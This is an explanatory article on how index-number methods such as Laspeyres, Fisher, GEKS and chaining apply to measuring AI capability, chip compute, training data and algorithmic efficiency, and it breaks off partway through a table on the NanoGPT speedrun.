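# Index numbers for AI progress: measuring capability, compute and efficiency over time

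## What an index number is and why AI progress needs one

An index number is a single figure that compares a collection of unlike quantities or prices between periods, relative to a base. For the consumer price index, a familiar example, a statistical agency sets the cost of a basket of goods and services, such as bread, rent and haircuts, at 100 in a base year. A later reading of 112 means that the basket costs 12% more. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, credit Joseph Lowe with setting out such an index in some detail in 1823. Lowe suggested a new basket every five years, and index theorists have dealt with the need to keep changing the basket ever since.

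The same problem is more severe for progress in artificial intelligence. Researchers usually track it through benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models, or through training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). No single test, chip or model stays in use long enough to provide a long series. The tests that distinguished the best models of 2020 no longer distinguish those of 2026, and almost nobody runs the old models on the new tests. A comparison over several years therefore has to link different tests, chips or models, and the result can depend heavily on how they are linked.

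### How the frontier shifts

The frontier means the best models in a stated set, at a given date and by a stated measure. It shifts when the tests change, when different models take the lead, or when the set of models visible to outsiders changes.

Tests change because each one is useful only for a limited time. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, a benchmark can only rank models that score somewhere in the middle, and models now pass through that range quickly. Bad and terrible models both score 0% on a hard benchmark, while good and superb models both score 100% on an easy one. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.

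Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common benchmark saturation is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), so a gap of half a standard error gives 0.78 and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. The index was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Secret test questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

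The count of 29 is uncertain. The formula measures only how tightly the top models cluster, so five models clustered at 20% would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation and admit that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. Changing the assumptions about the standard error moved most benchmarks into a different one of the five bands but left their ranking much the same. Still, about half of the widely used tests could not reliably rank the best models.

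The leading models change faster than the tests used to measure them. According to *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a model every 116 days on average in 2024, every 55 days in 2025 and every 29 days in early 2026. An index also depends on which models it includes. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a series restricted to open models tracks a different frontier.

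Some models are also unavailable to outsiders. One model from April 2026 combined all of these shifts. Anthropic's own results put its Claude Mythos Preview first on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). It scored 100 on the cybersecurity test Cybench, so that test can no longer rank the top models. Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

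METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that the internal frontier was about two months ahead of the public one on average. The estimate comes from its report on February and March 2026, which is quoted in a revised text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The gap may have grown since. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing Axios, described the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones but gave no measurement. Of the 20 AI researchers who addressed the question in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

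*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess. Sometimes the scores do not exist. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reported that Anthropic used an internal system called Model 2, stronger than its Mythos 5, for software engineering and other work, but did not run its full set of tests on the model because it had no plan to release it. An index built on public models can therefore slow down when companies withhold models and jump when they release one, even if research advances steadily.

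SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era and an agentic era, and recommends judging each era's models and benchmarks separately instead of plotting one continuous trend. This is sensible for studying whether open models are closing the gap with closed ones, but it doesn't help determine whether AI improved faster from 2024 to 2026 than from 2020 to 2022. That comparison needs a common scale, and anyone who makes it without building one openly is assuming one.

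### Formulas for two periods

Two hypothetical language models, A and B, each cost $1 per million tokens in month 0. A token is a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. In month 1 the developer of A halves its price for a promotion, and users rush to A, doing work they would have done later. In month 2 A's price returns to $1 and demand for it slumps.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Quantity of A | Quantity of B |
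|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Month 1 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 100 | 10 |
| Month 2 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 2 | 10 |

In the formulas below, p(i,t) is the price of item i in period t, q(i,t) is its quantity in millions of tokens, and s(i,t) is its share of total spending. The sums and products run over the N items, and each formula compares period 1 with period 0.

- Laspeyres, which prices the old basket: Σ p(i,1) q(i,0) / Σ p(i,0) q(i,0)
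- Paasche, which prices the new basket: Σ p(i,1) q(i,1) / Σ p(i,0) q(i,1)
- Fisher, the geometric mean of those two: √(Laspeyres × Paasche)
- Törnqvist, which weights each item by its average spending share: exp( Σ ½[s(i,0) + s(i,1)] × ln[p(i,1)/p(i,0)] )
- Jevons, the unweighted geometric mean of the price ratios: Π [p(i,1)/p(i,0)]^(1/N)

The basket of month 0 cost $20 and would cost $15 at month 1 prices, so the Laspeyres index is 0.75. The basket of month 1 costs $60 and would have cost $110 at month 0 prices, so the Paasche index is 0.545. The Fisher index is 0.640. A's share of spending rises from a half to five sixths, an average of two thirds, so the Törnqvist index is 0.5 to the power of two thirds, or 0.630. The Jevons index ignores quantities and is 0.707. Prices therefore fell by 25% according to the Laspeyres index and by 45% according to the Paasche index, and both calculations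 are correct.

Index theorists choose between formulas partly by checking whether they have the properties a good index should have. The time reversal test requires the index from month 1 back to month 0 to be the reciprocal of the index from month 0 to month 1. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes fail this test. In 1896, the Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson was so upset by how many common formulas failed it that he proposed giving up index numbers altogether. The Fisher index passes it and the twenty other tests on Diewert and Shimizu's list, and the Törnqvist index is usually close to the Fisher index when the changes are moderate.

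Every price index has a matching quantity index, because the two should multiply to the change in spending. Spending tripled from $20 in month 0 to $60 in month 1, so dividing 3 by the Fisher price index of 0.640 shows that quantity rose by a factor of 4.69. Any error in the price index therefore produces the inverse error in the measured growth of output.

A capability index also lacks the spending data that supplies the weights in a price index, because nobody spends money on benchmark scores. Whoever combines the scores has to get weights from somewhere else or treat all the benchmarks as equal, as Jevons treats prices.

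### Chaining and chain drift

An index covering more than two periods can be fixed-base or chained. A fixed-base index compares every period directly with one base period. A chained index multiplies together the changes between successive periods.

Agencies chain price indexes because products leave the market. In *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, a working paper of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024) found that the average desktop computer model stayed on the market for 24 months. Of the desktop models on sale in January 2011, about a tenth remained after two years and almost none by the end of 2020, which left practically nothing for a direct comparison of 2020 with 2011.

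In the example, both models are still available in month 2, so we can use either method. Every price is the same in month 2 as in month 0, so a sensible index should equal 1.

| Formula | Month 0 to 1 | Month 1 to 2 | Chained, month 0 to 2 | Direct, month 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 0.750 | 1.833 | 1.375 | 1 |
| Paasche | 0.545 | 1.091 | 0.595 | 1 |
| Fisher | 0.640 | 1.414 | 0.905 | 1 |
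| Törnqvist | 0.630 | 1.414 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Jevons | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1 | 1 |

Chain drift occurs when a chained index doesn't return to its starting value even though everything it measures has. The chained Laspeyres index ends 37.5% too high because it gives the rise in A's price more weight than the fall. It weights the fall by the small purchases of month 0 and the rise by the much larger purchases of month 1.

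The chained Fisher index drifts in the other direction, for a subtler reason. Its link from month 0 to month 1 uses quantities of A of 10 and 100, and its link from month 1 to month 2 uses 100 and 2. If demand for A had returned to 10 as soon as the price recovered, the second link would have been 1.563, the reciprocal of the first, and the index would have returned to 1. Because demand was still only 2, the index ended at 0.905. The error remains even if demand recovers to 10 in month 3, because with prices unchanged, every price ratio in the new link is 1 and the index stays at 0.905.

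Diewert and Shimizu give a similar example based on Dutch supermarket records, in which sales of a detergent rose about a thousandfold when its price halved. The chained Laspeyres index ends at 1.872 and the chained Fisher index at 0.979, so a better formula greatly reduces the drift but does not eliminate it.

The Jevons index gives the same result whether two periods are compared directly or through a chain of intermediate periods, because its weights don't change. This property is called circularity. Konüs and Byushgens showed in 1926 that any formula that has it, equals 1 whenever prices are unchanged, and does not depend on the units of measurement must be a geometric average with constant weights. Irving Fisher had objected in 1922 that constant weights are wrong in principle, since comparing 1913 with 1914 requires different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915. An index that compares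 only two periods at a time cannot, in general, both keep its weights up to date and give the same result for direct and chained comparisons.

### Multilateral methods

A multilateral index uses all the periods at once, so that results do not depend on the path between them. The best-known version is GEKS, after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc. Between any two periods it takes the geometric mean of all the indirect comparisons, one through each period in the data. With F(r,t) for the Fisher index from period r to period t, and T periods in all:

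GEKS(0,t) = [ Π F(0,r) × F(r,t) ]^(1/T), with r running over every period

There are three routes from month 0 to month 2. The routes through month 0 and through month 2 are both the direct comparison, which gives 1. The route through month 1 is the chained index, which gives 0.905. The GEKS index is the cube root of 1 × 0.905 × 1, or about 0.967. The same calculation gives 0.661 from month 0 to month 1 and 1.462 from month 1 to month 2, and these multiply to the same 0.967, apart from rounding. GEKS is therefore consistent between periods, unlike the chained and direct Fisher indices. But a third of the chained route's error (on a logarithmic scale) remains, because GEKS averages it over three routes.

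The time-product-dummy method reaches consistency by regression:

ln p(i,t) = a(t) + g(i) + error

Each period gets one number, a(t), for its general price level, and each item gets one, g(i), for how expensive it normally is. The price index from period 0 to period t is exp[a(t) − a(0)]. Items can enter or leave the data as long as enough of them appear in more than one period to link the periods together. An item seen in only one period doesn't affect the index, because its g(i) adjusts to fit its one price exactly. Epoch AI's benchmark model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a related structure, with one number for each AI model's ability and one for each benchmark's difficulty.

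If every item is available in every period and all observations count equally, this regression reproduces Jevons, so in the example it gives 0.707 and then 1. Statisticians generally prefer to weight each observation by its share of spending, so that obscure products count less than popular ones. In the example, weighting makes the result worse, because the index ends at 0.941 instead of 1. A's heavy sales in month 1 pull the regression's estimate of its normal price toward the promotional price, to about a sixth below B's. At $1, A then looks overpriced, so month 0, when A made up half of spending, looks more expensive than month 2, when it made up a sixth.

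Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, includes a strong identity test among the tests for multilateral methods. It requires equal prices to give equal price levels, whatever the quantities are. GEKS and the weighted regression both fail it here. Diewert also lists a test that requires equal quantities to give equal quantity levels, and describes a multilateral index that passes all his tests except the one for prices. That index may be the better choice for measuring output or capability. Diewert adds that building the quantity index directly, instead of dividing spending by a price index, handles new products better.

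Diewert and Shimizu recommend GEKS for collections in which few products come and go. When turnover is high, GEKS comparisons between distant periods rely on the few products present in both and become unreliable, so they prefer the weighted regression if the products are close substitutes. The regression's drawback is that, taken literally, it assumes all prices move in proportion. AI models turn over quickly, and whether they are close substitutes depends on the task.

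### Products that improve

All of these formulas need a price for the same product in two periods. A matched-model index is a price index that follows only products on sale in both periods. This is the simplest way to hold quality constant, but it misses changes that occur when one product replaces another, such as when a new model does twice as much at the old model's price. A hedonic index holds quality constant by using a regression of price on measures of quality, such as memory and processor speed for a computer or benchmark scores for a language model. The regression estimates a product's price in a period when it was not on sale, and the compiler uses that estimate in an ordinary formula such as Törnqvist.

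Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler argue that an index can hold quality constant in every link without holding it constant over the whole chain. A hedonic comparison of two adjacent months evaluates prices at the average features of the goods sold in those months, and the next link uses a new and usually higher average. Adding up the links leaves a term that depends on how far average features have moved. This term vanishes if quality stands still or if the market value of each feature never changes, but neither is likely for electronics. They call this problem comingling and show that GEKS shares it, because all but two of its routes run through some third period.

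To see how much chaining matters in practice, they used monthly retail sales records, by barcode, for six kinds of electronic goods from 2011 to 2020. They compared a chained Törnqvist index with a weighted time-product-dummy index, and filled in missing prices from the same regression so that the difference would not come from how each index treated new and departing products.

| Price change, % a year | Chained Törnqvist | Weighted time-product-dummy |
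|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers | −11.6 | −5.7 |
| Notebook computers | −15.7 | −7.6 |
| Tablets | −16.7 | −13.8 |
| LCD televisions | −26.9 | −17.5 |
| Dot matrix printers | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Calculators | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Over the whole decade, television prices fall to about 4% of their starting level in the chained index and 15% in the weighted regression. The chained index falls faster in all four fast-improving categories. A new television model gains market share while its price is high relative to its own lifetime average, then loses share as its price drops below that average. Because the weighted regression compares each price with that average, this pattern pushes its index above the chained one.

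These gaps between the two methods are errors in the chained index only if the regression is right, and in the two-model example above the regression ended further from the truth than GEKS did. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler also left outliers in their data. Most important for AI, they limit the finding to goods whose prices and shares follow this life cycle, and say that it tells little about information technology services, which improve quickly without following that cycle. Access to a language model is such a service. The bias therefore need not run in the same direction for AI, but the choice of method could still matter a lot, since two respectable methods applied to the same television sales differed by more than nine percentage points a year.

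### Revision and splicing

A multilateral index estimates all periods together, so adding a new period can change the figures for old ones. If month 3 repeats month 2 exactly, in prices and in quantities, GEKS then has four routes from month 0 to month 2. Three of them give 1 and the one through month 1 gives 0.905, so the fourth root of their product is 0.975. The figure for month 2 moves from 0.967 to 0.975, although the data for month 2 have not changed.

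Statistical agencies are typically not allowed to revise a consumer price index. They therefore run the multilateral method on a window of fixed length, move the window forward when new data arrive, and splice the newest figure onto the series already in print. In the example the new window covers months 1 to 3, and within it the index for months 2 and 3 alike stands at 1.414 times its value in month 1. The splices differ in where they attach the new window:

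- The movement splice takes only the latest change. There was none between months 2 and 3, so the figure for month 3 is 0.967.
- The window splice attaches at the earliest month that both windows contain, here month 1, with its published figure of 0.661. Multiplying by 1.414 gives 0.935.
- The half splice attaches at the middle of the old window. With only three months that is month 1 again.
- The mean splice takes the geometric mean over all the months that the windows share, which gives 0.951.

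Another option is to let the window grow, re-estimate everything and publish only the newest figure. That gives 0.975 for month 3, while the figure already published for month 2 is 0.967, so the index rises slightly in a month when no price changed. All of these figures should be 1. Diewert and Shimizu conclude that splicing reintroduces a little chain drift and that the best way to splice is still unsettled.

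Compilers of AI indices face no such ban and can revise freely, but a revision can change the meaning of a forecast or policy threshold tied to last year's score. The blogger datamager reports that a version change in another index, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, moved its published numbers by about 30% on average, and offers an alternative whose past scores never change when new benchmarks are added. Frozen scores are easier to cite, but they preserve any errors in the early benchmarks.

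## Counting computing power and training data

Companies replace their chips every year or two, so measuring total computing power means adding old chips to new ones. This requires a weight for each type of chip, just as a price index requires a weight for each product. The need for weights complicates a measurement that looks easier than measuring capability because each chip has a known peak speed. The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public count, and its figures for the same chips grow at very different rates depending on the weights.

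### Chip equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip's weight is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because the leading companies now use them widely for training and inference (running a trained model). Using 16-bit numbers instead would rarely change a chip's weight, since most chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An exception is Google's TPU v4, which has the same peak rate for both and so counts as 0.14 of an H100 with 8-bit numbers and 0.28 with 16-bit numbers.

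In the language of index numbers, this is a quantity index with constant weights. It has no chain drift, and using a different chip as the unit would rescale every quarter by the same factor and leave growth unchanged. Growth does depend on which property of the chip sets the weights. A table of sales that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026 lists units, constant prices and H100 equivalents for each type of chip, which is enough to compare three sets of weights for Nvidia's sales:

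| Weight given to each chip | Q4 2022 | Q4 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip counts as one | 174,000 chips | 466,000 chips | 2.7× |
| Constant price | $2.5 billion | $11.4 billion | 4.6× |
| Peak 8-bit operations | 77,000 H100e | 450,000 H100e | 5.8× |

During that year Nvidia's customers moved from the A100 to the H100. A plain count of chips does not reflect this upgrade, and the price weights reflect only part of it. The table lists an A100 at $12,000 and an H100 at $25,000, a ratio of 0.48 to 1, whereas the ratio of their peak operations is 0.32 to 1.

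A statistical agency would normally prefer the price weights because prices show what a product is worth to its buyers, but chip prices are a doubtful guide to this. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia cut down to comply with US export rules for China, has 0.15 times the H100's operations but cost about half as much. Its buyers had few legal alternatives, and the chip kept most of the H100's memory performance, which a count of operations leaves out. AMD's MI300X also cost half as much as an H100 but has 1.3 times its peak operations. Either AMD's buyers got a bargain or the peak figure overstates what they could do with the chip, and probably both to some extent.

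### Where the figures come from

Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so the quantities are estimates too. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue that the company reports for AI computing each quarter, divides it among chip types using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each part by an estimated average price:

units sold = computing revenue × the chip type's share of it ÷ average price

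Epoch bases its figures for Google's chips on earnings commentary from Broadcom, which supplies them, and on a model of their production costs. It relies mainly on one disclosure of volumes and evidence from large data centers for Amazon, and on outside analysts for Huawei.

Nvidia's chief executive provided a check on this method when he disclosed total shipments outside China through October 2025. He reported 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, but the model undercounts the newer, more powerful chips, so it may understate recent growth in computing power. Errors for other companies are probably larger. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

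The performance data are manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can fall well short of them. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips, whereas an economist's measure of capital stock, such as the one the researchers Douglas and Verstyuk build for AI, would normally allow for depreciation. Counting retired chips matters little while sales grow this fast, because chips sold in the last two years make up most of the total.

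### Two growth rates from 2026

In October 2026, Juniewicz and You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This measures additions to capacity, using the sales database and its 8-bit weights. Growth had been roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. It has shown signs of slowing further since then, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

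Three weeks later, Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* compared all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2025. This stock had grown 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations and 4.6-fold in its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps.

The second figure uses a different weight, Epoch's Inference Performance Index. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the index as an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. With so much stored text, the size and speed of the memory or the links between chips often limit performance more than arithmetic does. By this measure a GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, counts as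 eight H200s. The H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, but the two have the same weight in H100 equivalents.

By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied 50% of the stock's peak operations and 73% of its agentic capacity. Their average advantage over all other chips is therefore about 2.7 times greater when measured by agentic capacity than by peak operations.

| Growth over a year | Chips sold in a quarter | All chips sold to date |
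|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations | 2.5× (average since 2024) | 2.6× |
| Agentic inference capacity | 3.3× | 4.6× |

The 3.3-fold growth in sales is from the second quarter of 2025 to the same quarter of 2026. It is lower than the stock's 4.6-fold growth, so the stock's growth has to slow unless sales speed up again. If each year's additions were 3.3 times those of the year before, the stock would grow about 3.6-fold in the next year, and its annual growth would then approach 3.3-fold. Epoch also expects a slowdown because it puts the next step, from the GB300 to a Rubin chip, at 2.2-fold rather than eightfold.

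The 90% interval around 4.6 runs from 4.2 to 5.1. It reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, but not about whether the index is the right one. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput. This shortfall doesn't affect the growth estimate if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but if they fall short by less because their software is more mature, 4.6 is too high.

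A simplified case shows how both growth rates can be correct. A company owns 100 old chips and buys 100 new ones, each equivalent to 2.5 old chips for training and 4 for running agents. Its training capacity rises 3.5-fold, from 100 to 350, and its capacity for running agents rises fivefold, from 100 to 500. To combine the two into one figure, the company would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of work. If it spends more of its computing time on agents every year, those weights will go out of date, like an old consumer basket.

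### Earlier series for computers

Economists faced the same choice with ordinary computers. William Nordhaus, in work published in 2001 and 2007, built very long series for the cost of computation. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) explains his method and extends his work to 2022. Nordhaus rejected hedonic regression because it adjusts for a fixed list of inputs, such as memory, while the features that make computers faster change over time. He instead measured output in millions of instructions per second, adjusted for the type of instruction and converted to 32-bit units, much as Epoch converts chips to 8-bit operations. He then divided the yearly cost of owning the machine by its output, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use.

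Coyle and Hampton replaced these standardized operations with scores on the SPEC benchmarks, which time real applications. The benchmarks changed between the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions, so they chained the scores together through reference machines that appear in more than one version. Performance rose about a hundredfold after 2000. SPEC scores measure either how long a computer takes to finish a single task or how many tasks it completes in a given time. Progress on single tasks slowed around 2005, when processors stopped getting faster clocks and got more cores instead, but throughput kept improving at its old rate until about 2015. The date of the slowdown therefore depends on whether the user has one task or many, and the gap between 2.6 and 4.6 for AI chips has a similar cause.

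The choice matters less over longer periods because the total change is so large. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports, from an Epoch AI comparison of technologies, that the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year from 1940 to 2001. That compounds to a fall of around 80 billion-fold over 61 years, and even a tenfold error in the total would change the annual rate by only about four percent.

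### The world's chips and one model's training

The stock of chips determines how many operations the world can perform per second. The training compute of a single model depends on how many chips its developer used, for how long and how efficiently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At peak 8-bit speed, which no real system sustains, the whole stock could perform that many in about five hours.

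Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds. In early 2026, Epoch estimated that the world's stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the compute used in a training run grows fivefold a year while the stock grows 3.3-fold, runs must take a share of the stock that rises by about half every year, last longer, or use chips more efficiently.

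That share could still rise, because the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The trend can't continue indefinitely, and the evidence for it is getting weaker because many developers no longer disclose enough to calculate training compute. The largest known training run is therefore only a lower limit on the size of the largest actual run. Counting operations also leaves out improvements in algorithms, which get more from each operation.

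### Training data

Developers usually report training data in tokens, but the length of a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that on a sample of English text, tokens averaged 3.17 characters in Llama 2 and 3.94 in Llama 3. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, or 7.5 times as many. If the English sample is representative, Llama 3 trained on about 9.3 times as many characters.

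Differences between languages are larger. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Byte counts don't depend on the tokenizer, but they still vary by language because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character in many Asian scripts.

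A second difficulty is that developers use some text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repeated tokens are worth. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new data that would be equally useful. The fitted constant R* was about 15.4. After R repetitions, repeating a token once more is worth e^(−R/R*) times as much as adding a new token.

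| Passes through the data | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Value of one more repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 U | 1 U | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 U | 3.7 U | 0.82 |
| 16 | 16 U | 10.6 U | 0.38 |
| 40 | 40 U | 15.2 U | 0.08 |

Four passes over a dataset are almost as good as four times the data, while no amount of repetition is equivalent to more than about 16.4 times the original. These figures hold only for repeating a whole dataset with an ordinary training method, so an index of data can't use them as a general conversion rate. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of training. This harmed a model with 800 million parameters, which performed like one half its size.

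Other training methods get more from repeated data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) studied language models that learn to fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting the next one. For these models, repeated data remained nearly as useful as new data for up to about 100 passes.

Data quality is even harder to put into a formula. *DataComp-LM* (2024), by Li, Fang, Smyrnis and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled measurement. It fixes the model and the training method, lets researchers choose data from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens, and scores the result on 53 tests. The resulting ranking of datasets may not hold at another scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), by Goyal and colleagues, found that the best filter for models trained on images and captions depends on the compute available. Developers with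 little compute should train only on the best data, but those with more would have to repeat it so often that fresh data of lower quality becomes more useful. The formula above gives the same result for text. After 40 passes over the good data, a new token needs only 8% of a good token's initial value to be more useful than another repeat.

No index of training data has become generally accepted, mainly because the value of a page of text depends on what else is in the dataset, how often the model has seen the page, how large the model is and what the developer wants the model to do. A page therefore can't have a constant weight in an index, unlike an H100, whose peak speed is the same whatever other chips its owner has. Market prices can't supply the weights either, since developers collect most of their text from the web without buying it.

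Some researchers have tried to adjust the count for data quality. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with an interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds a single number for data quality to the usual equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. The researchers tested this equation by adding known amounts of noise to clean data, which makes quality easy to define. Real datasets differ in subject, style and accuracy, and nobody has shown that one number can describe all these differences.

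Newer training methods make even the raw quantity of training data ambiguous. Developers now train models on text that other models wrote, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successful attempts. Models can produce as many tokens as the developer will pay for, so the amount of such data depends largely on compute. The scarce inputs are good tasks and reliable ways to check the answers.

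## Compute needed for a fixed result: AlexNet and the NanoGPT speedrun

The simplest way to measure improvement in algorithms is to fix one task and one score, then track the least training compute needed to reach that score. This is like a price index for a single product, except that it tracks compute instead of money. When the compute needed falls by half, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

### Training to AlexNet's accuracy

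AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study from OpenAI, measured how much compute later networks needed to match it. Their own copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the pictures. They trained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each did at least as well, and calculated the compute as

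operations per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the training pictures. The table lists the networks that set a new record. The compute figures, from OpenAI, are in teraflop/s-days, each equal to a trillion operations a second for a day.

| Network | Date | Compute | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
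| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per epoch as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the epochs, so it reached the same result with about a quarter of the compute. Over seven years, the compute needed for that result fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Together, the 44-fold and 11-fold gains would have let a fixed budget pay for about 480 times as many training runs to the same result.

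The figure of 44 depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rates decline more smoothly during training, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold while barely changing final accuracy. Another bias lowers the figure, because only AlexNet's developers had tuned their network for AlexNet's accuracy, and more tuning of the others for that target could only have increased the gain.

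The rate was similar for a higher target on ImageNet: the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. It fell faster for other tasks. In English-to-French translation, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. Hernandez and Brown also found an eightfold efficiency gain within a year for the board game Go and a fivefold gain within months for the video game Dota 2, but in both cases a single research group was refining its own system.

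Hernandez and Brown then combined algorithms and compute in one figure. The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and the AlexNet index had risen 25-fold by 2018, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in "effective compute". This assumes that a gain measured on a small image classifier also held for the largest systems of 2018, most of which were not image classifiers. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper.

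### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition has produced a similar index for language models, with far more data points. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in the shortest time. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%, as a geometric average. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Contestants can change almost anything except the FineWeb text, and must show with repeated runs that the average loss meets the target.

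METR counted 82 records from May 2024 to April 2026. Together they made training 33 times faster, which brought the time down to about 82 seconds. The first few records show how the steps multiply:

| Record | Main change | Minutes | Gain on previous record | Gain since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karpathy's program | 45 | – | 1 |
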